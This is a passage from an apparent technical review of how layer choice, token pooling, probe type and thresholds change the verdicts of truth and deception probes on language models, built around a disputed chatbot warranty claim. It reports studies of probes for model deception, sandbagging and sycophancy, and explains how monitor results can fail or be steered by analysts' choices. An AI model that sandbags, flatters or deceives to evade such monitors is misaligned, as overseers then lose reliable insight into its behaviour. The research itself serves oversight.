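
The choice of layer has also affected general claims about truth in models. Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12 and found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace spanned by the general and polarity-dependent directions. Poulis and colleagues found the same at layer 12, but their results for other layers suggest that this two-dimensional subspace is a passing stage in the model's processing.

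### Claims that need more processing

City sentences only require the model to recall a fact. Poulis and colleagues also built arithmetic statements with one to three operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes for these statements performed best at much later layers. At layer 12, a probe trained and tested on one-step arithmetic had an AUROC of only about 0.65, but probes for the same task did well at layer 25.

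An exception among the counting tasks supports the idea that the amount of processing matters. When the list had only two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", probes were nearly perfect and reached that level at about as early a layer as for simple facts. The model can handle this case by checking both cities, without counting. With three cities the AUROC fell to roughly 0.8, and with four or five it was only slightly lower.

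Even at a later layer, layer 25, true and false statements with two or three arithmetic operations were still heavily intermixed, and a probe trained on statements with two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyze the models' own answers, so some of these failures may occur because the models can't do the arithmetic. The harder statements are also longer, and they could not rule out an effect of length. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the relevant layers may differ in larger models.

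No single layer was best for all the tasks tested, and a conversation with a shop's chatbot could easily contain several kinds of claim. For example, "The warranty covers water damage" mostly requires retrieving a term from the chatbot's instructions, while "Your warranty has eight months left" requires subtracting dates. An expert who used one layer for the whole conversation might classify the first claim accurately but do hardly better than chance on the second.

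The wording around a statement also affects the choice of layer. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions under the two formats were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements performed much worse on the question format at particular layers. For the two-city lists, truth also became readable at a later layer in the question format. Adding the question without "Answer:" changed the directions much less. So an expert who selects a layer using bare statements cannot assume that the same layer will work when the model is asked to assess the disputed statement.

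The truth of the warranty statement also depends on text earlier in the conversation. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested how probes respond to such context. For example, a statement that New York has its shortest days in December might follow a premise that affirms or denies that December is winter there. They also used unrelated premises and premises made of random characters. These should not affect the score, but they often did, and the type of error depended on the layer, the model and the kind of data. A layer that works for isolated facts may therefore be a poor choice for a claim about the shop's terms.

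### The small effect of layer in the 2,000-probe study

Natarajan and colleagues attributed only 2.7 percent of the variance in AUROC on Gemma-2-9B to layer, but the earliest layer they tried was layer 20, nearly halfway through the model's 42 layers. This may explain the apparent conflict with the results above.

An invented example shows how much one extra layer could change such a share. Suppose that probes average an AUROC of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.78 at three layers, and that all other choices together contribute a variance of 0.01. The variance between layers is then about 0.00027, or 2.6 percent of the total. If the analysis also includes an early layer where the average is 0.40, the variance between layers rises to about 0.030 and its share to 75 percent, even though the model and the first three layers are unchanged.

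The two studies also measured different things. Natarajan and colleagues tested deception probes, and nobody seems to have reported a reversal for those like the one on negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues found little difference between layers 4 and 25 when they tested a city probe on other plain city sentences, but the difference appeared when they changed the kind of sentence. The 2.7 percent figure is good evidence that the choice of layer within the second half of Gemma-2-9B has little effect on a deception probe's overall ranking, but it doesn't justify treating all layers as interchangeable.

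### Rules for picking a layer

Researchers usually follow some rule rather than picking a layer by hand, but the rules aim at different things.

Causal patching has the advantage of finding activations that affect the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark used it to select layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, the last layer in the group of influential activations that patching found over the end of the statement. They report similar visual results across a broad middle range of layers, but they used layer 12 for the plot that shows plain and negated city sentences at right angles, because this misalignment appears and then resolves over successive layers. Patching also requires a prompt in which the model judges a statement, and the activations that matter for that judgment may differ from those that matter when a chatbot writes a reply.

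Another rule compares how far apart the true and false groups are with how spread out each group is. The version that Poulis and colleagues give for layer ℓ is

*R*(ℓ) = (‖μ<sub>true</sub> − μ‖² + ‖μ<sub>false</sub> − μ‖²) / (Var<sub>true</sub> + Var<sub>false</sub>)

where μ<sub>true</sub> and μ<sub>false</sub> are the average activations of the two groups, μ is the overall average and Var is the variance within a group. For example, let each activation be a single number. If the true statements are at 3 and 5 and the false ones at −3 and −5, the averages are 4 and −4 and the ratio is (16 + 16) / (1 + 1) = 16. If the true statements are at 0 and 8 and the false ones at 0 and −8, the averages are the same but the ratio is only 1. The rule selects the layer with the highest ratio.

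The result depends on which statements go into the calculation. In a layer where negated statements separate in the opposite direction to plain ones, plain statements alone can give a high ratio. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the averages of the true and false groups could coincide, making the ratio 0. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, included plain, negated and compound statements for each topic and used the rule to choose layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-2-7B they found a clear peak for only one topic, Spanish translations, which leaves little basis for preferring any layer. Poulis and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for each of their tasks and found that it peaked at different layers.

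Layer 12 is also where the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were about equally strong, which complicates one of Bao and colleagues' conclusions. They trained probes on plain statements, tested them on negated ones, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues attribute this pattern to more capable models representing truth more consistently. That may be right, but they probed each model at only one layer. Poulis and colleagues got both failure and success on negated city sentences from Llama-3.1-8B by changing the layer.

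A third approach is to train a probe at every layer and keep the layer with the best validation score. This works poorly when many layers are close to perfect. If the probe is trained only on plain city sentences, a rule that breaks ties in favor of the earliest layer, like the one von Klinski and colleagues use, could easily select one of the layers where the probe classifies negated sentences backwards.

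The two older probes that von Klinski and colleagues moved to later layers show how much depth can change the results. One is the instruction-pair probe, and the other comes from a single pair of answers, "Yes" and "No", to the question "Are you being deceptive?" The table shows the AUROC at both depths in Llama-3.3-70B. In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 is 13, and the probe should still rank the correct answer higher.

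| Probe | Layer | Different instructions | Same persona instructions | Belief test | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| Instruction pair | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The later layers gave only part of the intended advantage. Moving the instruction-pair probe to layer 22 improved two of these scores and lowered the other two, one of them from about chance to 0.170. The second probe at layer 36 nearly always ranked the correct answer higher in the format test but never did so in the belief test. An expert who had validated it only on the format test would have had good reason to choose layer 36 and would have ended up with a badly misleading probe.

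Choosing the best layer and reporting its score on the same data also inflates the score, though the effect can be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which isn't about truth, estimated the inflation at 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task.

Ying and colleagues instead chose the layer where probes trained on one domain scored best, on average, when tested on another. A probe that relies on a surface feature of one dataset is less likely to score well on this test, so the rule seems better for an expert whose disputed statement differs from the training data. They first selected five promising layers using logistic regression and an average over tokens, then compared other probe types and token rules, so they could have excluded a layer that works best with the final token before trying that token. In every model family they tested, the best layer was the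 same for the base and chat versions, which is some evidence that the choice isn't just noise.

The simplest option is to fix the depth as a fraction of the model's layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that the accuracy of truth probes peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covered. Bao and colleagues selected layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, both about 40 percent of the way through. But at that depth in Llama-3.1-8B, the general direction has only just caught up with the polarity-dependent one. Although a fixed fraction prevents an expert from choosing the layer after seeing the result, someone still has to choose the fraction.

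### Combining layers

If no layer is best for everything, researchers could use several. *HalluTracer* tested this on six models and three datasets of labeled statements. The researchers trained a probe at each layer on the activations just after the statement. They then compared the scores from the single layer that best separated the training examples with an equally weighted average of the scores from all layers.

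The average had a higher AUROC on held-out statements in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. The gains ranged from about 0.006 to 0.05, and the mean AUROC rose from 0.875 to 0.897. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the selected layer varied between datasets.

| Dataset | Layer selected most often | AUROC, single layer | AUROC, average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 28 | 0.824 | 0.836 |
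| TrueFalse | 21 | 0.963 | 0.973 |
| HELM | 13 | 0.856 | 0.888 |

The selected layer was also unstable within datasets. The researchers split each dataset into five parts and repeated the selection five times, leaving out a different part each time. The selected layer varied in 14 of the 18 combinations. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, they got five different layers on HELM. Presumably several layers were about equally good there, so a small change in the training examples could change which one was selected. This matters little for the AUROC of a whole dataset, but two experts who followed the same selection rule on slightly different samples could read the disputed statement at different layers.

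Learning a separate weight for each layer made almost no difference. Learned weights had a mean AUROC of 0.896, against 0.897 for the simple average, and the two never differed by more than 0.0072. The *HalluTracer* analysis attributes this to the fact that most of the information about truth in the differences between layers is already in their average. Learned weights also need more data, because the method has to estimate 528 variances and covariances of layer scores for a model with 32 layers. With a sixteenth of the training data, they scored below the simple average in every combination, by 0.002 to 0.092.

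An expert has less room to choose when averaging all 32 layers of a model equally than when picking one of them. Choosing which layers to average leaves far more room, because 32 layers can form more than 4 billion different sets. Published methods use different sets. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers between 30 and 90 percent of the way through a model. In *HalluTracer*, results improved as the number of evenly spaced layers averaged rose from two to four to eight, but which half of the network worked better depended on the model. An expert could therefore defend averaging only the later half for some models but not for others.

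Other choices remain even if everyone uses all the layers. *HalluTracer* reads one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in each layer, choosing the head with the best training score. Reading the layer's full activations instead made little difference on two datasets but raised the AUROC by about 0.02 on HELM. Replacing the mean of the layer scores with the median changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, but it could still reverse a close verdict. If five layers give the disputed statement scores of −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 1.4, the mean is 0.2 and the median is −0.1. With a threshold of 0, the mean gives "true" and the median gives "false".

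An average can also hide disagreement between layers. The *HalluTracer* comparisons trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset, so they don't show how well averaging works when the verdicts at some layers reverse on a new kind of statement. Suppose a probe trained on plain sentences gives "Paris is not in Australia" a score of −3 at each of layers 4 to 10 and a score of 1 at each of the other 25 layers. The average is 0.125, so the verdict is "true" by a small margin. If the seven early scores were −4 instead, the average would be about −0.09 and the verdict would be "false", even though the scores at 25 of the 32 layers were on the correct side.

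## The choice of token position and averaging rule

Researchers who agree on the training data and layer still have a separate vector for each token of a statement such as "The warranty covers water damage", so they need a pooling rule to get a single score. The choice of rule barely affects the result in some studies and reverses it in others.

### One set of scores, opposite verdicts

Suppose an expert's probe gives high scores to tokens that resemble parts of false statements, and the decision threshold is 0. Leaving out the full stop, the disputed statement has five tokens with these scores:

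| The | warranty | covers | water | damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

An expert who averages the scores gets −0.1 and the verdict "true", while one who takes the highest score gets 1.5 and the verdict "false". The next table lists other common rules and the usual reason for each.

| Pooling rule | Reason for using it | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | Its vector can draw on everything before it | −0.2 | True |
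| Mean over the response | The evidence may be spread over the whole text | −0.1 | True |
| Mean of the last two tokens | The claim is nearly complete, and one odd token matters less | −0.5 | True |
| Exact answer token | Whether the reply is true depends on these words | 1.5 or −0.2 | False or true |
| Maximum | A lie may take up only a few words of a long reply | 1.5 | False |
| Highest mean of two neighboring tokens | As for the maximum, but one odd token matters less | 0.55 | False |
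| Follow-up question | The model's answer may reflect its whole earlier reply | From a new token | Either |

The exact answer token depends on what the customer asked. If the question was "Does the warranty cover water damage?", the answer is in the word "covers". If it was "What does the warranty cover?", the answer is "water damage", and the last token of that phrase scores −0.2.

The comparison is a little biased against the maximum, because the highest of five scores can't be lower than their mean. Each rule should have its own threshold, set using statements known to be true or false. The maximum also produces more false alarms on longer text. If each token of a true statement had an independent 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, the maximum would wrongly flag 23 percent of five-token statements and more than 99 percent of 100-token replies. Scores of neighboring tokens are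 usually correlated, so the real increase would be smaller. The mean can miss a short lie in a long reply, because five tokens have only a twentieth of the weight in a 100-token average.

With a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring them gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. The results can differ if the probe converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 before averaging. For example, scores of 4, −1.5 and −1.5 have a mean of 0.33, which is above the threshold of 0. If they are converted first, their mean is 0.45, which is below the equivalent threshold of 0.5. So "we averaged over the response" can describe two procedures that give different verdicts.

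### Where the evidence sits in the text

No rule is best for every kind of text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six rules for recognizing conversations in which a model's actions could do serious harm. The rules that took every token into account did best, and using only the final token consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Taking the maximum did nearly as well as the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words revealed the stakes there.

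In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that probes for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B did best on the final token, with an AUROC of 0.879 on a new subject, and worst when they averaged across tokens. In the sycophancy data, a supposed professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the model either agrees or names the right country. The replies share a template and differ mainly in the last word. For deception, logistic regression did better with averaging (AUROC 0.722 on new datasets) than with the last token (0.571). But a simpler probe, based on the difference between the two groups' average activations, reached 0.696 with the last token, so the effect of choosing that token also depended on the type of probe.

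Testing a probe on data like its training data may not reveal these differences. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. The table shows their results on a scale where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is chance.

| Tokens read | Same data as in training | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the response | 0.58 | 0.25 |
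| Last token of the response | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| One random token of the response | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Mean of prompt and response | 0.33 | 0.06 |

On one task, the last token did worse than a token picked at random. The first column of scores comes from a different task, and an expert who saw only that column could reasonably treat the last token and the mean as interchangeable.

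A token's position can also help predict whether a claim is false. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that describe images and found that an object's position in the caption predicted hallucination about as well as established detectors that read the model's internals. Several of those detectors' scores also correlated strongly with position. A truth probe's scores could likewise track position if false claims tend to come later in replies than true ones, so an expert who reads a different position in each reply should check for this.

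### Exact answer tokens and what followed

Much of the recent interest in token position goes back to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), who let models answer freely instead of limiting them to a word or two, then trained probes to detect wrong answers. They define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring any text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer is "Hartford". They gave a language model a few worked examples and had it find these tokens.

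Probing Mistral-7B-Instruct at the exact answer instead of the last generated token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same change raised the AUROC on trivia only from 0.81 to 0.83. The signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer, then fell and partly recovered toward the end.

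Exact answer tokens are a good choice but no longer clearly the best one. Later work still assumes that a few tokens carry much of the information, but looks for easier ways to find them. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the last token of the first sentence, because models often state their answer by then and long outputs can become repetitive or drift off topic towards the end. This requires neither the correct answer nor a second model. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) trains the detector and the token selection together. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) learns features for every token and keeps the maximum of each feature across tokens. Averaged over four question-answering benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.011 to 0.048 higher than that of the method of Orgad and colleagues, depending on the model.

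A probe's score at the answer token can also depend on information from the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to all later tokens. This changed the probe's prediction for some answers but hardly affected it for others. They found the same split when they removed the question and ran only the answer through the model. The cases that depended on the question tended to involve facts the model knew well. An expert who replays only "The warranty covers water damage", without the customer's question and the shop's instructions, could therefore get a different score from the same token. The difference might be large here, since the model can only know this shop's terms from its instructions.

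Reading too early causes another problem. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that existing probes confidently label tokens such as "the", "city" and "of" as true or false before the sentence has made a claim. It recommends reading at the token that completes the claim, but notes that this position isn't known in advance. Earlier signals can still be useful. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a probe on the small model Pythia-1.4B detected errors with an AUROC of 0.663 just before the first output token and 0.580 four tokens later. The earlier signal could warn that the model is likely to get a question wrong, but it can't be used to judge particular words, because the model had not yet written them.

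### Asking the model afterwards

With a follow-up question, the expert doesn't have to find the right token in the reply, but does have to choose the question. *Did you lie?* (2026) compared three wordings, which asked whether the model had lied, been honest or given a truthful answer. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the proportions of lies and honest answers classified correctly) was 0.82 for the first and 0.79 for the other two. But the original wording did worse than the alternatives on some models, including Qwen 3.5 4B, so the wording can still affect the result in a particular case even though the medians are close.

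The benefit of adding a question about truthfulness also varies by model and dataset. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added such a question after the reply, together with the answer "Yes", before applying the probe. For Llama models this helped a lot on one dataset, slightly on another and not at all on a third. For Qwen models it lowered the AUROC across datasets.

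Software defaults can also determine part of the choice without the expert noticing. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models that had used an answer key whether they would have given the same answer without it. By default, the software that formats the conversation removed the model's earlier reasoning once the follow-up question was added. Keeping the reasoning raised the AUROC for all the models and both wordings in this comparison, although the gain was negligible for two probes on Kimi K3.

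The warranty case raises a more basic objection. The allegation concerns the model's activations while it was producing the statement, but a follow-up probe reads activations from later, when the context contains the finished statement and a question that casts doubt on it. The model might only then process the conflict with the shop's instructions.

### Tokens for training and tokens for scoring

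A pooling rule can determine both which activations a probe is trained on and which activations of the disputed statement the finished probe is applied to. Papers often use the same rule for training and scoring, but the rules can differ.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that a probe can do worse when it is fitted with one token rule and tested with another. They fitted probes to the last token of true and false answers in three models, and the probes had AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.969 on the last token of new answers. When they applied the same probes to every token and kept the maximum score, the AUROC fell by 0.051 in Llama, 0.092 in Qwen and 0.101 in Gemma. When they instead averaged the activations and refitted the probes to those averages, it fell by only 0.007 to 0.016.

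This seems to conflict with *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, where the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. But that method used the maximum while learning its features, whereas Sadeghi and Becker applied it to a probe trained only on last tokens. They note that their result doesn't show that a probe trained on all tokens would do worse. The difference in training probably explains the conflicting results, but the methods and tasks differ in other ways too.

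A mismatch between the token positions used for training and testing can also make a signal look absent. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes for uninstructed deception failed at the last token of the prompt, and concludes that there was little signal there. But a probe trained on response tokens could fail at that position even if a signal existed. To rule this out, one would have to train a probe at that position.

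Developers sometimes deliberately use one rule in training and another in deployment. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that can be trained with a weighted average over tokens but, in deployment, use only the highest-scoring token for each part of the probe. This is meant to stop a long harmless context from drowning out a short harmful passage.

Even training on "all tokens" can mean different things. In von Klinski and colleagues' reconstruction of the Goldowsky-Dill probe, each token is a separate training example. A 50-token reply then counts ten times as much as a five-token reply, unless the researcher corrects for length. If the researcher first averages over the tokens in each reply, the two replies count equally.

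### The September 2026 pooling experiment

In one experiment, changing the pooling rule reversed the effect of rewriting the responses. A researcher who had tested deception probes on five small models in August 2026 wanted to know why probes trained on role-played lies ranked sandbagging answers backwards. Those probes averaged over the whole response, so the change in format from free-form dialogue to tagged multiple-choice answers was a plausible cause.

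The researcher rewrote each sandbagging response as "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option the model had chosen. This should have helped if the format was causing the problem. In exploratory tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, removing only the tags made little difference. The full template helped on the Llama model when the probe averaged over the whole response, but whether it helped or hurt depended on which tokens the probe read. The researcher therefore focused the main test on the pooling rule, and used the exploratory Llama data to choose the last four tokens as the alternative.

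The researcher then froze the protocol and the main measure, which was the template's effect on AUROC under whole-response averaging minus its effect under last-four averaging. They analyzed Llama-3.2-3B only after that. This model had not been used to design the experiment, although it was one of the five models in the August tests.

For each rule, they trained a logistic regression probe on 287 role-play responses, using activations from about 27.5 percent of the way through the model. They used the same tokens for training and scoring, and applied each probe to both versions of 912 sandbagging responses.

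| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95 percent interval of 0.350 to 0.448. A researcher who used only whole-response averaging could have concluded that the original format caused about three quarters of the shortfall from chance, while one who used only the last four tokens would have found that removing the format lowered the probe's AUROC. They would also have disagreed about whether there was a reversal to explain, because the AUROC on the original responses was far below chance with whole-response averaging and slightly above chance with the last four tokens. The probe was not a usable detector under either rule.

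The researcher later found that the code had treated some role-play responses in the training data as new messages, although they continued replies that the dataset had already begun. With this mistake corrected, the template raised the AUROC from 0.218 to 0.419 with whole-response averaging and lowered it from 0.570 to 0.376 with the last four tokens, a difference of 0.395 between the two changes. This check was not part of the frozen plan, but it makes the mistake an unlikely explanation for the result.

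The researcher also set out several limits:

- They tried only one template. It always puts the answer near the end and removes the model's reasoning, so the effect could come from position, length or the missing text rather than from format.
- The confirmation covers one model family. In the exploratory tests on Gemma-2-9B, the template barely changed the AUROC under whole-response averaging.
- As in the August tests, a larger model had written the responses.
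- Most of the deceptive responses came from one source of questions and most of the honest ones from another. A score based only on the source had an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have responded to this cue.

Within each source, the template also raised the AUROC under one rule and lowered it under the other, which counts against the last explanation. But this check is weak because one source had only 21 deceptive responses and the other had only 29 honest ones.

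The missing reasoning seems the most serious of these problems. The original labels depended partly on it, and a bare answer to a multiple-choice question may not express any deception, so it is unclear what AUROC a perfect deception probe should get on the template version. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that the choice of tokens can change a conclusion than it does for any explanation of why the August probes failed.

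It also doesn't show whether the training tokens or the scoring tokens caused the reversal, because the researcher changed both together. Scoring each probe under both rules would help separate the two effects.

The September experiment also does not contradict the original work on larger models. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. Its published settings excluded the earlier reasoning from scoring, whereas the whole-response average in the September experiment included it.

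### Why the token rule can look unimportant

Natarajan and colleagues, however, attributed only 0.6 percent of the variance in AUROC on Gemma-2-9B to the token rule. The small effect is probably due largely to their training data. The paired replies have identical words, so the instruction can affect the activations at every token. Reading the first five tokens or all but the last five should therefore capture much the same contrast. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, by contrast, most of the difference is in one word.

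The options Natarajan and colleagues compared were also fairly similar: the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat-format tokens. They did not include the maximum, the exact answer or a follow-up question.

Analysis of variance can also understate how much a choice matters. The share for a choice reflects its average effect over all the other choices, so effects in opposite directions cancel out. In the September experiment, the original responses have an average AUROC of 0.399 over the two pooling rules, and the template versions 0.407. An analysis of variance on the experiment's four AUROCs would therefore attribute about 0.1 percent of the variance to the template, 38 percent to the pooling rule and 62 percent to the interaction between the two, even though the template changed the AUROC by about 0.2 under each rule, in opposite directions.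 A small share for the token rule in another study could hide reversals in the same way, although Natarajan and colleagues describe the interactions they found as minor.

The disputed statement looks more like the sycophancy data than the instruction pairs. Its true counterpart might be "The warranty excludes water damage", which differs in one word near the middle. Averaging would dilute that difference, and the final token would reflect it only if the model had carried it forward. An expert could test this by scoring such pairs under each rule, with the same chatbot and instructions, before scoring the disputed statement.

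## The choice of probe type and decision threshold

Two experts who use the same training statements, layer and token can still reach different verdicts on "The warranty covers water damage". They must also choose a probe type, which is the method for drawing the boundary between true and false examples, and a threshold for turning the resulting score into a verdict. Published comparisons often find only small differences in accuracy between the common probe types, but two standard probes trained on identical data can still give the same statement opposite verdicts. The threshold can also matter a great deal. Correcting it for one well-known probe lowered the detection rate to 73 percent, from the reported 95 to 99 percent.

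### Three standard linear probes

Every linear probe computes *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*. The types differ in how they find the weights.

The simplest type is the difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, does the same for the false ones, and subtracts:

*w* = μ<sub>true</sub> − μ<sub>false</sub>

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also accounts for how much activations vary within each group:

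*w* = Σ<sup>−1</sup>(μ<sub>true</sub> − μ<sub>false</sub>)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each group's own average. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth, and more to those in which they vary little. Both methods usually set *b* so that a score of 0 falls halfway between the two groups' averages.

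Logistic regression has no such formula. It converts each score to a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), and searches for the *w* and *b* that minimize the average over the training statements of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

plus an optional penalty, λ‖*w*‖², where *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first part punishes confident mistakes. The penalty punishes large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ.

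Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA if the activations in each group follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the groups have the same covariance. Sadeghi and Becker add that no score can have a higher AUROC than LDA's under these conditions.

Real probes have limited data. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, there are about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances to estimate, often from a few hundred statements. When there are fewer statements than numbers in each activation, some boundary will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, however they are labeled. Logistic regression without a penalty then moves toward the boundary with the widest margin, and Marks and Tegmark show that this boundary's direction can differ from the one that represents truth. With a very strong penalty and equal numbers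 of true and false statements, logistic regression instead finds a direction close to the difference of means. The result therefore depends on the penalty, which an expert who reports only "logistic regression" has not specified.

### Two standard probes that disagree

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Activations for true statements average (1, 1) and those for false statements average (−1, −1). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. The disputed statement's activation is (3, −0.5).

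| Probe | Weights | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 2) | 2 × 3 + 2 × (−0.5) | 5 | True |
| Linear discriminant analysis | (0.5, 8) | 0.5 × 3 + 8 × (−0.5) | −2.5 | False |

The first number, 3, is above the average for true statements, but it varies so much that this is weak evidence. The second number is three standard deviations below the average for true statements and one above the average for false ones. LDA therefore gives most of the weight to the second number, while the difference of means treats both alike.

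Neither score looks close to the threshold. The logistic function converts them to 0.993 for the difference of means and 0.076 for LDA. If both groups are Gaussian, the probes have AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.998, respectively, on statements of this kind. Many published probes have lower AUROCs than either, yet these two would give different verdicts on roughly 16 percent of the statements.

On this evidence alone, an expert should prefer LDA. It ranks statements better, and if true and false statements are equally common, 0.076 is the correct probability that the disputed statement belongs to the true group. But this assumes that the disputed statement comes from the same population as the training data. Suppose that appearing in a customer conversation lowers the second number in a statement's activation by 1, whether or not the statement is true. Without that shift, the disputed statement's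 activation would be (3, 0.5), and LDA would score it 5.5 and classify it as true. The shift changes LDA's score by 8 and the other probe's by only 2.

Marks and Tegmark follow a rule that reflects this risk. They correct for covariance when they test a probe on statements from its own training dataset, and otherwise use the plain difference of means. A warranty statement from a shop's chatbot is unlikely to resemble sentences about cities, so an expert following their rule would probably use the plain difference and reach the verdict "true". But an expert who had trained the probe on warranty questions put to the same chatbot could make a good case for LDA.

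There are also many probes between the two. Sadeghi and Becker study the family

*w*<sub>λ</sub> = (Σ + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>(μ<sub>true</sub> − μ<sub>false</sub>)

where *I* is the identity matrix. Setting λ to 0 gives LDA, and as λ grows the direction approaches the difference of means. In the example, the disputed statement's score is 6/(4 + λ) − 1/(0.25 + λ), which is 0 when λ is 0.5. Any smaller value gives "false" and any larger value gives "true".

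Some adjustment of this kind is hard to avoid in practice. In an 8,192-dimensional activation space, Ying and colleagues found that their data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions, so plain LDA would divide by the tiny, poorly estimated variances of the rest. One natural choice is to set λ to the average variance, 2.125 in the example, which gives a score of about 0.56 and the verdict "true". But Sadeghi and Becker caution that this setting depends on how one estimates the covariance and does not balance a probe's uses in general.

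### Accuracy and influence on the model

An expert might also prefer the difference of means because its direction has more influence on the model's answers than the one that best sorts the examples. That influence matters here because the customer's allegation is about what the model represented.

Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model's answer moved toward "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements as true with as much confidence as it does true ones. For probes trained on city sentences in LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate on the statements used in this test. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

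*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports a less favorable result for the difference of means, which had the weakest effect of four probe directions across 16 models and three datasets. On a standardized scale it scored 0.155, compared with 0.439 for the paper's own method. This test measured how much each direction changed the probability of the correct words compared with random words of the same length, so the numbers aren't comparable with those of Marks and Tegmark. But an expert could still cite published results for or against the difference of means.

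### Probes trained without truth labels

Some probes need no true/false labels. The best known is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart.

This is attractive in a dispute because nobody can accuse the expert of choosing convenient labels. But the method can't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gives 0.9 to the first sentence and 0.1 to the second separates them as well as one that gives 0.1 and 0.9. The researcher has to set the sign, usually by checking statements whose truth is known. An expert who set it after seeing the disputed statement's score could choose the verdict.

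Setting the sign in advance removes that freedom, but the sign can still be wrong for the disputed statement. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes ranked plain sentences correctly and negated ones backwards, and an unsupervised probe could fail in the same way. On the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, contrast-consistent search was about as accurate as the supervised probes, but it influenced the models' answers less than the difference of means did in most of their comparisons.

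### Small neural networks

A small neural network can find patterns that no linear probe can. It passes the activation through one or more layers of units and combines their outputs into a score. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets it to 0 if it is negative.

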